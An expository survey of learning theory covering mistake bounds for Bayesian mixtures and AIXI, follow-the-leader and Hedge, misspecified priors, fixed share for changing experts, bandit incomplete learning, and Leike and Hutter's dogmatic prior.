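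A mixture divides the probability it gave to the data so far between the possible next digits, so the parts add up to the original amount. The scores of the best hypotheses need not add up this way, which is why the proof loses the logarithm. In the example, the best score is 1/N before the digit appears and 1/N for each of the two continuations, so the total doubles. Poland and Hutter show that together these excesses can add as much as 1/w to the mixture's limit.

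A large total error is not always harmful. In Poland and Hutter's second example, the truth is a fair coin, and N equally weighted rival hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, halving the bias each time. The total squared error is again proportional to N, but it builds up very slowly. Each time the bias halves, ruling out the rival takes about four times as many flips, but the squared error per flip falls to a quarter, so each rival adds about the same amount to the total. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable because the forecasts soon become nearly right, but they regard the first example as critical because the error stays large for about 1/w rounds.

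A single-hypothesis learner can act on a false hypothesis forever and still do well. Suppose that every digit is 0, that the true hypothesis has prior weight 1/8, and that a rival with prior weight 7/8 assigns probability 2⁻ᵗ to a 1 in round t. The rival starts with a lead of 1.95 nats, and its forecasts approach the truth so quickly that the total evidence against it never exceeds 1.25 nats. The learner therefore acts on the rival forever, but it predicts 0 in every round after the first. More generally, *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) proves that if the truth is one of a countable set of hypotheses, the MAP forecast for the entire future converges to the true one, whether or not the learner ever identifies the truth.

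### Hutter's universal agent

Weighing every hypothesis doesn't always guarantee a logarithmic limit. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) proposed an agent, later named AIXI, that extends Solomonoff's mixture from predictions to actions. Its hypotheses are programs that determine what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

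Hutter tested the theory on the simple task of predicting a fixed sequence of zeros and ones. The agent names the next digit and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the shortest program for the sequence is K bits long and the agent plans only one round ahead, then

$$\text{number of errors} \;<\; 2^{K+O(1)},$$

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. Since the prior weight of the truth is about 2⁻ᴷ, this is again proportional to 1/w.

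The proof tracks the total weight of the hypotheses that fit the agent's experience. Suppose the agent answers 0 and gets no reward. It then discards every hypothesis under which 0 would have earned a reward. These had at least as much weight as the hypotheses under which 1 would have earned a reward, because otherwise the agent would have answered 1. The true hypothesis is in the second group, so each error removes at least as much weight as the true hypothesis has. The total weight starts at 1, so there can be at most about 2ᴷ errors.

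Halving fails because the two probabilities the agent compares need not sum to 1. In ordinary prediction, the next digit is either 0 or 1, so the more probable digit has at least half the weight. The agent instead compares the chance that 0 earns a reward with the chance that 1 does, and both can be tiny because under many hypotheses neither answer earns a reward. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.05%, the agent answers 0, and an error removes only 0.1% of the weight.

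With hand-picked hypotheses, such an agent really can be this slow. Let the truth be that the answer 1 always earns a reward, and let rival i be that only the answer 0 in round i ever earns one. If all N hypotheses have equal weight and ties go to 0, the agent answers 0 for N − 1 rounds and is wrong every time, even though it considers every hypothesis. (An agent that planned several rounds ahead would try 1 immediately, since an answer that might pay forever is worth more than one that might pay once.)

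Hutter suspected that the universal agent does better than this, with errors proportional to K, but admitted to having only weak arguments. One was that the agent's rule looks very similar to Solomonoff's. The other was that Hutter had tried and failed to construct a sequence on which the agent makes more errors. None of the rivals above ever rewards the answer 1, but the universal prior also includes their mirror images at comparable weights, which may be why such a sequence is hard to find.

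Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed the question as open and called the existing bound "too weak to be of practical importance". Bounds on the future errors of Solomonoff's mixture replace K with the complexity of the truth given the data so far. Hutter notes that the agent's credences don't follow that quantity, so the same replacement isn't justified as a way around the weak bound.

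When actions have delayed effects, each wrong hypothesis can cost more than one mistake. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent that acts on whichever surviving hypothesis promises the most reward and keeps to it until an observation contradicts it. For N deterministic hypotheses, the agent's prospects are more than ε below the best possible in at most

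$$N\,\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}$$

rounds, where each reward is at most 1 and counts γ times as much for every round of delay. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 1, that is about 23 rounds per hypothesis, or 24 million for 2²⁰ of them. A false hypothesis can mislead the agent for many rounds before the promised reward fails to arrive.

### Follow the leader

If every hypothesis is sometimes wrong, a single mistake no longer eliminates one, and the same hypotheses can take the lead repeatedly. The single-hypothesis rule is then called "follow the leader", because in each round the learner follows the hypothesis with the smallest loss so far. According to *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), the rule's regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. If outcomes are independent and one hypothesis is clearly better, the lead soon stops changing and the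 rule works well.

A learner that always copies the leading expert can be wrong every round, even with only two experts. Suppose one expert always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. The outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, and the first expert starts half a mistake ahead. The learner copies the first expert and is wrong, which puts the second expert half a mistake ahead. It then copies the second expert and is wrong again, which restores the original lead. After a million rounds, the learner has made a million mistakes and each expert has made 500,000.

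A deterministic weighted vote does no better here, because with two experts the majority is simply the leader. The solution, as with the weighted majority algorithm, is to choose an expert at random, so that the leader is only slightly favored when the scores are close. The standard algorithm, Hedge, picks each expert with probability proportional to e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. As η grows, Hedge turns into follow the leader. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version that lowers η over time and has an expected regret of at most √(T ln N) after T rounds with N experts. For two experts and a million rounds, this means at most about 833 more expected mistakes than the better expert, compared with 500,000 more for follow the leader.

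The leader never stops making mistakes in this example because neither expert is right, so the evidence never permanently favors either one. If the learner also considered the hypothesis that the digits alternate, that hypothesis would take the lead within a few rounds and keep it.

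## When the truth is excluded or the world changes

Even a mixture learner can go on making mistakes forever if the truth has a prior weight of zero or changes over time.

### Cromwell's rule and the merging of opinions

Cromwell's rule forbids credences of 0 and 1 in matters of fact. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended giving a small credence, perhaps one in a million, even to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. With a credence of 0, you would still not believe it if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

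The rule is easy to follow for hypotheses you have thought of, but a hypothesis missing from the list also has a credence of 0, even though nobody chose that number.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a condition under which a Bayesian learner's forecasts must merge with the truth. The learner must give a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the true distribution, including events that concern the whole infinite future. Then, with probability 1, the largest gap between the learner's probability and the true probability of any future event shrinks to zero. Two learners who both meet the condition therefore end up agreeing, so statisticians call this the merging of opinions. A mixture that gives the truth a positive prior weight w always meets the condition.

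A learner can still do well without meeting the condition. Suppose the pump operator spreads credence evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 100%. After k failures in n days, the operator's probability of a failure tomorrow is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which converges to the true rate. The condition fails because any exact long-run rate, such as 10%, has zero probability. The forecasts still converge because they only require hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, and no finite number of days could show whether the rate is exactly 10% anyway. However, the total divergence from the truth keeps growing, at about half the logarithm of the number of days, instead of stopping at ln(1/w).

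### Settling on the closest wrong hypothesis

If no hypothesis on the list is close to the truth, the learner still becomes confident. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos give the argument for a finite list in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025). On average, the log-odds between two hypotheses change each round by the difference between their divergences, so the closest hypothesis eventually has almost all the credence.

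Suppose the pump fails on 10% of days, but the operator considers only rates of 1% and 4%. The divergences of these rates from the truth are 0.1445 and 0.0335 nats, so the log-odds move toward 4% by an average of 0.111 nats a day. Even an operator who starts with a credence of 0.999999 in the 1% rate reaches even odds after about 125 days, and soon becomes almost certain of 4%. If a failure costs 20 units and a backup costs 1, an operator who believes in either rate won't buy the backup, although the true rate justifies it. The operator therefore makes a mistake every day forever, even after abandoning the original false belief.

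The closest hypothesis doesn't always lead to the best actions. If the operator considers rates of 4% and 30%, they again come to believe the 4% rate, because the 30% rate has a larger divergence, 0.116 nats. But an operator who believed the 30% rate would buy a backup every day and never make a mistake.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, credence may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner thinks it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time. Each toss moves the log-odds up or down by 1.1 nats. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 90% chance that the learner has a credence above 0.999999 in one hypothesis. Over an endless run, the learner switches which hypothesis it favors infinitely many times.

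### A good classifier that loses to lucky ones

A Bayesian with an infinite list of hypotheses may not settle on the one closest to the truth. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004) constructs a problem in which the learner keeps classifying badly even though it gave a good classifier plenty of prior weight.

A classifier is a rule that assigns yes or no to each case. In one version of the problem, the good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and there are infinitely many bad ones that are each wrong 30% of the time. The bad ones are always right on easy cases, which make up 40% of the total. On hard cases, each has an even chance of being right, independently of the others.

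Bayes' rule applies only to hypotheses that assign probabilities, so the learner has to convert each classifier into such a hypothesis. The standard way is to assume that the classifier errs at random, at the same rate in every case. Some cases are harder than others, so none of the resulting hypotheses is true.

After 1,000 cases, about 600 of them hard, a given bad classifier has a chance of about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of having been right every time. But the list is infinite, so one with a perfect record probably appears somewhere around position 2⁶⁰⁰. If the prior falls slowly along the list, this lucky classifier has a prior weight of around 2⁻⁶²⁰. The good classifier has made about 200 errors, a record that has a probability of about 2⁻⁷²² under a hypothesis with a 20% error rate. The odds therefore favor the lucky classifier by about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, although it will still be wrong in 30% of future cases.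 When it errs, other lucky classifiers further down the list replace it, and their lead over the good one grows as the data accumulate.

A higher initial credence in the good classifier only postpones the problem. If it starts at 0.999999, the bad classifiers share a total weight of one millionth, which is a disadvantage of 20 bits.

The mixture gives more weight to the lucky classifiers because together they make better probability forecasts. They all agree on easy cases and split about evenly on hard ones, so the mixture is nearly certain on easy cases and gives each answer a probability of about 50% on hard ones. Its log loss averages 0.6 bits per case. The hypothesis based on the good classifier assigns a 20% chance of error to every case, and its log loss averages 0.72 bits. Bayes' rule favors the better forecasts, even though the learner only needs the right answers.

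In the journal version of the paper, Grünwald and Langford (2007) show that if the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, a learner that acts on the most probable classifier can be wrong up to about 36% of the time, however much data it sees. They prove that a full Bayesian vote can be wrong about 26% of the time, and they suspect that the true maximum is also about 36%.

They also prove an upper limit on the vote's errors. Each wrong vote adds at least one bit to the learner's log loss, because the learner gave the right answer a probability of at most one half. The learner's total log loss can't exceed that of the best classifier's hypothesis by more than log₂(1/w), where w is the prior weight of that hypothesis. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, its hypothesis has a log loss of 0.081 bits per case, so in the long run the vote is wrong at most 8.1% of the time. The prior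 weight again adds only a one-time logarithmic term, and the mistakes continue because the hypotheses are false.

Adding mixtures of the hypotheses to the list doesn't always solve the problem. In Grünwald and Langford's counterexample, one of three classifiers, chosen at random for each case, is right, and the other two copy the same coin flip. Each classifier is wrong a third of the time. An equal mixture makes better probability forecasts than any one of them, but its majority vote always follows the coin flip and so is wrong half the time.

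A learner can avoid the trap by looking at error rates directly. One such rule picks the classifier with the lowest total of its error rate so far and a penalty,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w)+\ln m}{2m}},$$

where w is now the prior weight of that classifier and m is the number of cases. After 1,000 cases, a good classifier with a prior weight of one half scores about 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, while the lucky one scores 0 + 0.47. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule eventually does almost as well as the best classifier on any problem of this type.

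They concede that their exact problem is unlikely to come up in practice. The trouble also can't arise with a finite list, or with any set of classifiers simple enough for the data to rule out lucky records. But false assumptions about errors are very common. When they described the list of classifiers to three Bayesians and asked how each would proceed, all three chose the same conversion.

### Learning more slowly

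Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behavior when fitting curves to simulated data. In their simplest experiment, about half the points lie exactly at the origin and the rest scatter around a flat line. The flat line is the best curve and has substantial prior weight, but all the learner's hypotheses wrongly assume equal scatter everywhere. After 100 points, the learner gives more weight to complicated curves that predict badly.

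Their repair is to reduce the effect of the evidence. The learner raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis θ to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(\text{data}\mid\theta)^{\eta}.$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner never learns. The update multiplies the log-odds from each piece of evidence by η and leaves the prior unchanged. With η = 0.4 in the classifier example, the good classifier loses 289 bits for its errors instead of 722. The lucky classifier still loses about 620 bits for its prior, so the good classifier stays ahead.

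Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a low enough rate works in their setting because, below a critical value of η, the modified rule is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating on a different set of hypotheses, one of which is true. The usual guarantees then apply. The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so their SafeBayes method estimates a good rate from the data. It tries several rates and picks the one that would have given the lowest average loss if each point had been predicted by a single hypothesis, drawn at random according to the learner's credences. Scoring the forecasts of the whole mixture doesn't work, because a mixture of bad hypotheses can forecast well. In the curve-fitting experiment, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well.

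A lower rate also slows learning even when nothing is wrong. At η = 0.4, the pump operator who needed 96 days to give up the 1% hypothesis would need 240.

A lower learning rate also can't add a missing hypothesis. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once credence has concentrated around the closest hypothesis, changing the learning rate has almost no effect on predictions. An operator who considers only 1% and 4% will still end up at 4%, just more slowly. SafeBayes could help in the curve-fitting experiment because ordinary Bayesian updating had failed to concentrate around the best hypothesis. McLatchie and colleagues add that if the closest hypothesis is badly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match actual frequencies, a lower rate will not fix it.

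Statisticians also disagree about how to choose the rate. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) lists several methods with different goals. One proposal is to compare the observed data with data simulated from the learner's beliefs. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a standard linear model with bell-shaped errors, this check can't be used to tell one rate from another.

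### How long a slightly wrong investor survives

A small permanent error does more harm when losses compound. Easley and colleagues model a market in which one of several states occurs each round, and each asset pays off in only one state. A Bayesian investor divides its wealth among the assets in proportion to its probabilities for the states. Each round then multiplies the ratio of two investors' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the state that occurred, which is also how Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses.

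Suppose a state occurs 70% of the time, and the investor's closest hypothesis assigns it a probability of 80%. The divergence is only 0.028 nats per round, but after 1,000 rounds the investor's wealth has typically shrunk by a factor of around a trillion relative to that of someone who knew the true probability.

Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses doesn't include the truth eventually loses its entire share of the market to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They also estimate how long the Bayesian can hold more than half the wealth in a two-investor market. The limits below omit constant factors, and ε is the distance between the closest hypothesis and the truth (0.1 in the example of 70% and 80%).

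| Competitor | Growth of its regret over T rounds | Survival time | If ε = 0.1 | If ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian that considers the truth | none | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Fast no-regret learner | log T | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Slower no-regret learner | √T | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |

They also simulated the 70% and 80% example, with a no-regret learner competing against the Bayesian. In the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time. In the last 500,000 rounds of a million-round run, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

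Whether a Bayesian investor gives the truth any prior weight matters far more than how much. Two Bayesians who both give it some weight can share the market forever, because a prior weight of w on the truth reduces an investor's wealth by at most a fixed factor of 1/w. Either of them would drive out a no-regret learner whose regret keeps growing, even if only logarithmically.

Easley and colleagues suggest a safeguard for an investor who isn't sure that the list is complete. The investor follows Bayes' rule while simulating a no-regret learner, and switches permanently to the learner if the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind. The allowed gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If the truth is on the list, a switch is very unlikely and the expected regret stays bounded. If it isn't, the regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds rather than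 linearly. The pump operator could similarly keep a count of failures and switch to forecasts based on that count if those based on 1% and 4% did much worse.

### When the best expert changes

A learner can also make unlimited mistakes when its list contains everything it needs but the right answer changes over time. Suppose expert A is always right and expert B always wrong for 1,000 rounds, and then they swap. The learner follows the weighted majority algorithm and halves an expert's weight after each wrong answer. At the swap, B has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of A. A's weight then halves each round, so the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes before it switches to B. If the swap came after a million rounds, the learner would make about a million mistakes.

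At the swap, the learner's credence in A is about 10⁻³⁰¹ short of 1. No sensible person would start with a prior that extreme, but the learner reached it by responding correctly to good evidence.

The pump operator has the same problem. Suppose the operator starts with equal credence in failure rates of 1% and 10%, and the pump fails on 1% of days for 1,000 days, then wears out and fails on 10%. The first 1,000 days add about 71 nats of evidence for the 1% rate. After that, each day adds an average of 0.1445 nats for the 10% rate, so the operator needs about 494 days and 49 failures to return to even odds.

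The learner's mistakes after the swap are consistent with the mistake bounds for weighted majority. After 2,000 rounds, the learner and both experts have each made about 1,000 mistakes, so the learner has done about as well as the best fixed expert. But someone who followed A before the swap and B after it would have made none. If the experts keep swapping every 2,000 rounds, the learner is wrong for the first half of every period, so its mistakes grow without limit.

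### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with an algorithm called fixed share. After the usual penalties, each expert gives a small fraction α of its weight to the others. If there are n experts, the weights after the penalties add up to 1, and vᵢ is the weight of expert i, its new weight is

$$w_i=(1-\alpha)\,v_i+\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}v_j .$$

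An expert's weight can't fall much below α/(n − 1), however often it has been wrong. With two experts, halving penalties and α = 0.001, B's weight levels off at about 0.002 while A is right. After the swap, B's odds against A at least double every round, and the learner switches after nine mistakes instead of 1,000. It would still make only nine if A had been right for a million rounds before the swap. If α were one in a million, it would make 19, so the number of mistakes again grows only logarithmically as α shrinks.

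Fixed share is also an exact application of Bayes' rule. Olivier Bousquet derives it from a prior under which the best expert changes with probability α in each round. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) point out in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* that an ordinary mixture gives zero probability to every sequence with more than one best expert. This breaks Cromwell's rule by ruling out any change of best expert.

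This protection can make a learner less accurate when nothing changes. If the learner in the example follows the majority of the weight, it makes no extra mistakes, because A stays in the lead. But if it chooses an expert at random according to the weights, it follows B in about 0.2% of rounds. Over a million stable rounds that is about 2,000 mistakes, compared with about one for the ordinary algorithm. Learners that forecast probabilities can also do worse. An ordinary mixture of N experts loses at most ln N nats more than the best of them, however long it runs, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note. For two experts, that is 0.69 nats. With a share of 0.001, this extra loss can grow by about 0.001 nats every round, or 1,000 nats in a million rounds. Fixed share also makes the learner quicker to abandon a good expert after a run of bad luck.

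Herbster and Warmuth show that, if the best expert changes k times in T rounds, the extra loss compared with always following the best one is of the order of

$$k\log n+k\log\frac{T}{k}.$$

Roughly, the first term is the loss from having to find out which expert is now best, and the second is the loss from not knowing when the changes will come. To achieve this, the designer needs a share close to the actual rate of change. Koolen and de Rooij note that a badly chosen share causes a loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

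A learner can avoid choosing a rate by letting the share shrink over time. Easley and colleagues add 1/t² to every hypothesis's weight in round t and then rescale the weights. These additions have a finite total, so the regret stays bounded with high probability if nothing changes. If the world does change, the number of mistakes still grows with the length of the preceding success, but only logarithmically. In the swap example, the learner would make about 19 mistakes after 1,000 good rounds and about 39 after a million. Like fixed share, this method can only revive hypotheses already on the list.

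## Beliefs that prevent their own test

The pump operator sees every failure, whether or not they have paid for a backup, so each day brings evidence about both hypotheses. Many agents, however, see only the results of the actions they choose. If a false belief leads an agent to avoid the one action that would expose the error, the agent can repeat the same mistake forever. This can happen even if the agent is far from certain of the belief, the true hypothesis is among those it considers, and the world never changes.

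### The two-option threshold

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round. The familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has never tried the other option and knows only that its reward is either always 0.9 or always 0. The true reward is 0.9. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per round, so a reward of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to it.

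One try is enough to find out. If the option pays 0, the agent loses 0.5 and goes back to the familiar option. If it pays 0.9, the agent gains 0.4 in that round and every later one, which is worth 40. An agent with credence p in the 0.9 hypothesis should therefore try the option only if

$$40\,p \;>\; 0.5\,(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1}{81}\approx 1.2\%.$$

An agent that is more than about 98.8% sure of the wrong hypothesis never tries the option, and loses 0.4 a round forever.

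At the threshold, the odds on the wrong hypothesis are 80 to 1, or log-odds of 4.4 nats, far less than the pump operator's 13.8. But the familiar option yields 0.5 under both hypotheses, so choosing it provides no evidence and the log-odds never change. If the agent could see what the other option would have yielded, one round would rule out the wrong hypothesis at any credence below 1.

The agent's refusal to try the option is reasonable given its beliefs. Suppose 100 agents each have a credence of 1% in their own untried option, and exactly one of the options pays 0.9. If all the agents refuse to try, one of them loses 40 units and the other 99 save a total of 49.5, so refusing is the better policy if the agents' credences match the actual frequencies. If the agents are overconfident, they will never find out, because none of them tries its option.

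A more patient agent will try the option at a lower credence. If a permanent gain of 1 per round is worth H units to the agent, it tries the option whenever the odds against it are below 0.8H to 1. At a credence of one in a million, H must be at least 1.25 million. The patience required therefore grows in proportion to the odds, not to their logarithm.

### Incomplete learning

The economist Michael Rothschild studied this problem in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it picks. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild considered a seller with a finite set of prices and asked whether the best possible policy is certain to reveal the true demand eventually. In general it isn't, and economists call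 this incomplete learning.

If payoffs are random, the agent doesn't need to start out confident to get stuck. Suppose the unfamiliar option pays 1 with a probability of either 90% or 10%, and otherwise pays 0. The true probability is 90%, and the agent starts at even odds with the same discount factor of 0.99. Each payoff changes the odds by a factor of 9. The agent's best policy is to give up on the option once the zeros outnumber the ones by two, when its credence in the 90% hypothesis is 1/82. The agent has a 1 in 81 chance of reaching that point and abandoning the better option forever. A learner that saw every outcome could have the same bad luck, but later data would correct its belief.

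*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives a general reason why such an agent never goes back. If its choice depends only on its current beliefs, and it picks an option whose payoff it already knows, its beliefs don't change, so it makes the same choice in the next round. But this result depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the corresponding rule for an agent that doesn't discount the future leads to complete learning.

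Harrison and colleagues describe a trap that doesn't require extreme credence at any stage. A seller considers two models of demand. A customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. Both models give a 50% chance of a sale at a price of 1, so sales at that price provide no evidence about which model is right. The seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. That price is 1 when the seller's credence in the second model is two-thirds.

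If the seller starts with equal credence in the two models, its credence can drift toward two-thirds and stay there. This always happens if the second model is true, and half the time if the first is. The price then settles at 1, and the seller permanently loses 6% of its potential revenue if the second model is true, or 8% if the first is. This seller plans only one customer ahead, but McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who plans optimally for a discounted future can get stuck too.

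### A cost estimate that fits all the data

An agent can also get stuck by filling a gap in its data with a plausible guess. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives an example with three routes to the same destination. Three numbers describe each segment of road, and the segment's cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent knows the map and the numbers for every segment, but not the true weights, which are [1, 2, 0].

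All the routes contain four segments described by [1, 1, 1]. They differ in their remaining segments.

| Route | Remaining segments | True cost | Cost under the fitted weights [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The agent first takes the middle route because it has the fewest segments. It learns that a [1, 1, 1] segment costs 3 and a [1, 0, 0] segment costs 1. Weights of [1, 1, 1] fit these observations perfectly, and under them the middle route has the lowest cost. The agent therefore takes it forever. Each trip costs 13, which confirms the agent's prediction but is 1 more than necessary.

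The data show only that the first weight is 1 and that the other two add up to 2. Li and colleagues instead propose an agent that tracks which costs follow from what it has seen. It can work out that [0, 1, 1] costs 3 − 1 = 2, so the bottom route costs 14 and isn't worth trying. The cost of [0, 0, 1] could be anything, so the agent provisionally assumes it is zero and tries the top route. The cost is indeed zero, which determines all the weights. With d unknown weights, such an agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

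### Confidence that grows without a test

Greater patience solves the two-option problem, and Fudenberg and He (2026) prove in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* that it works much more widely. If an agent spreads its credence smoothly over all possible payoff probabilities, its average loss per round shrinks to zero as its patience increases, whatever the true probabilities are.

In one application, commuters choose between two routes. Route B always has a delay of 1/2. Route A has a delay of 1 with probability equal to the share of commuters who use it, and otherwise has no delay. Newcomers expect A to delay them three times in four. If their daily discount factor is less than 1/3, they all take B forever, even though A is empty and would have no delay. As commuters become more patient, the share on A approaches one half, which makes the two routes equally slow on average.

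Even a patient agent can fail to test a wrong belief if it concentrates credence on one exact hypothesis. In another of Fudenberg and He's examples, options A and B can each pay 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent is 90% confident that A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 0, and spreads the other 10% of its credence evenly over all possibilities. In fact, A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 1. The agent never tries B, however patient it is.

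The agent never tries B because playing A seems to test its favorite hypothesis without risking a round on B. If A ever paid anything but 0.5, the agent would know that the hypothesis was false. But A always pays 0.5, as the hypothesis predicts and many of the alternatives do not. The odds on the false hypothesis therefore rise from 9 to 1 to about 46,000 to 1 after 100 rounds and 4.5 million to 1 after 1,000. The agent becomes nearly certain that B pays nothing, even though it has no evidence about B. If it had thought the two options were unrelated, it would have had no reason to put off trying B.

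Confidence in a false hypothesis can also grow if the agent misreads the evidence. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who sometimes misread contrary evidence as support for what they already believe. Suppose 60% of signals favor the truth, and someone who believes the false hypothesis misreads a quarter of these. The other 40% favor the false hypothesis, so 55% of all signals seem to support it, and the believer's log-odds drift further from the truth, as they would at any misreading rate above one in six. A believer who has counted ten more signals for the false hypothesis than against it has a credence of about 98% in it, and an 87% chance of never returning to even odds. Trying new actions wouldn't necessarily help, because this believer already receives informative evidence in every round.

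### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that a belief of this kind can make AIXI, Hutter's universal agent, follow almost any policy, or rule of behavior. In their setup, rewards are between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is the discounted average of its expected future rewards.

The construction starts with any computable policy π, which serves as the dogma, and an ordinary universal mixture of computable environments, ξ. Leike and Hutter define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π prescribes. After the first disobedient action, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then choose a small number ε and define a new mixture:

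$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Every environment in the original mixture still has positive weight, so the new prior complies with Cromwell's rule.

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the ratio of their weights, and the agent's credence in ν stays at

$$\frac{\frac12}{\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

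If ε is 0.01, that is about 99%, after one round or after a billion.

Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent has obeyed so far and the expected value of continuing to obey is above ε, obeying is its only optimal action. Disobedience is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε at 0.01, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.02 from obeying will not disobey, even if disobeying would in fact earn the maximum reward of 1 in every round.

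The new prior divides the true environment's weight by 2/ε, which is 200 in this example. That would raise the limit on mistakes by at most eight for a learner that votes on yes-or-no predictions and sees every answer. But the same change can cause an agent that must disobey to discover its error to make a mistake in every round forever.

If the agent comes to expect an average reward of ε or less from obeying, the threat loses its force. The agent then has almost nothing to lose by disobeying, and the theorem no longer applies. The designer of the prior can make ε as small as they like, but not zero.

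Above that level, the agent can do very badly. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its dogma prescribes predictions that are right only every third time. Following the dogma earns an average of 1/3 per digit, so the agent keeps following it and does worse than random guessing. An agent that looks only one round ahead would abandon the dogma, because obeying is worth almost nothing to it whenever it expects the next prescribed prediction to be wrong.

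The agent can still forecast its own situation very accurately. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value; it remains wrong only about actions it never takes.

Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior unnatural, but they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal prior. A suitable choice of prior weights can also trap many Bayesian agents other than AIXI that learn by acting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the proof by giving each environment its own punishing twin, so that the construction works even if the mixture isn't one of the agent's hypotheses.

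### Exploration as a remedy

All these agents stop learning because they test an option only when the test seems worthwhile. The usual remedies make them explore even when it doesn't. In the two-option problem, the average number of mistakes before the agent first tries the better option depends on its exploration rule.

| Rule | Credence in the truth: 1% | Credence in the truth: one in a million |
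|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected discounted reward | unlimited | unlimited |
| Try the option at random in 1% of rounds | 99 | 99 |
| Thompson sampling, with a new draw every round | 99 | 999,999 |
| Optimism | 0 | 0 |

If the option's reward really is 0, an agent that follows any of the last three rules and stops after the first try loses only 0.5.

Forced exploration, as in the second row, makes the delay independent of the agent's credence, but it helps only if the exploratory action is informative. Harrison and colleagues simulated a seller who charges an experimental price whenever its credence is within 0.3 of the trap at two-thirds. With an experimental price of 0.5, the seller's average loss over 2,000 customers equaled the ideal revenue from about four of them. With an experimental price of 1, at which sales provide no evidence, the loss equaled the ideal revenue from about 144.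 They prove that with any experimental price other than 1, the total loss stays below a constant however many customers arrive, provided the range of credences around the trap that triggers the experiment is narrow enough.

For general environments, Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed by adding exploration to a Bayesian agent. The average gap between the value of BayesExp's policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever prior the agent uses.

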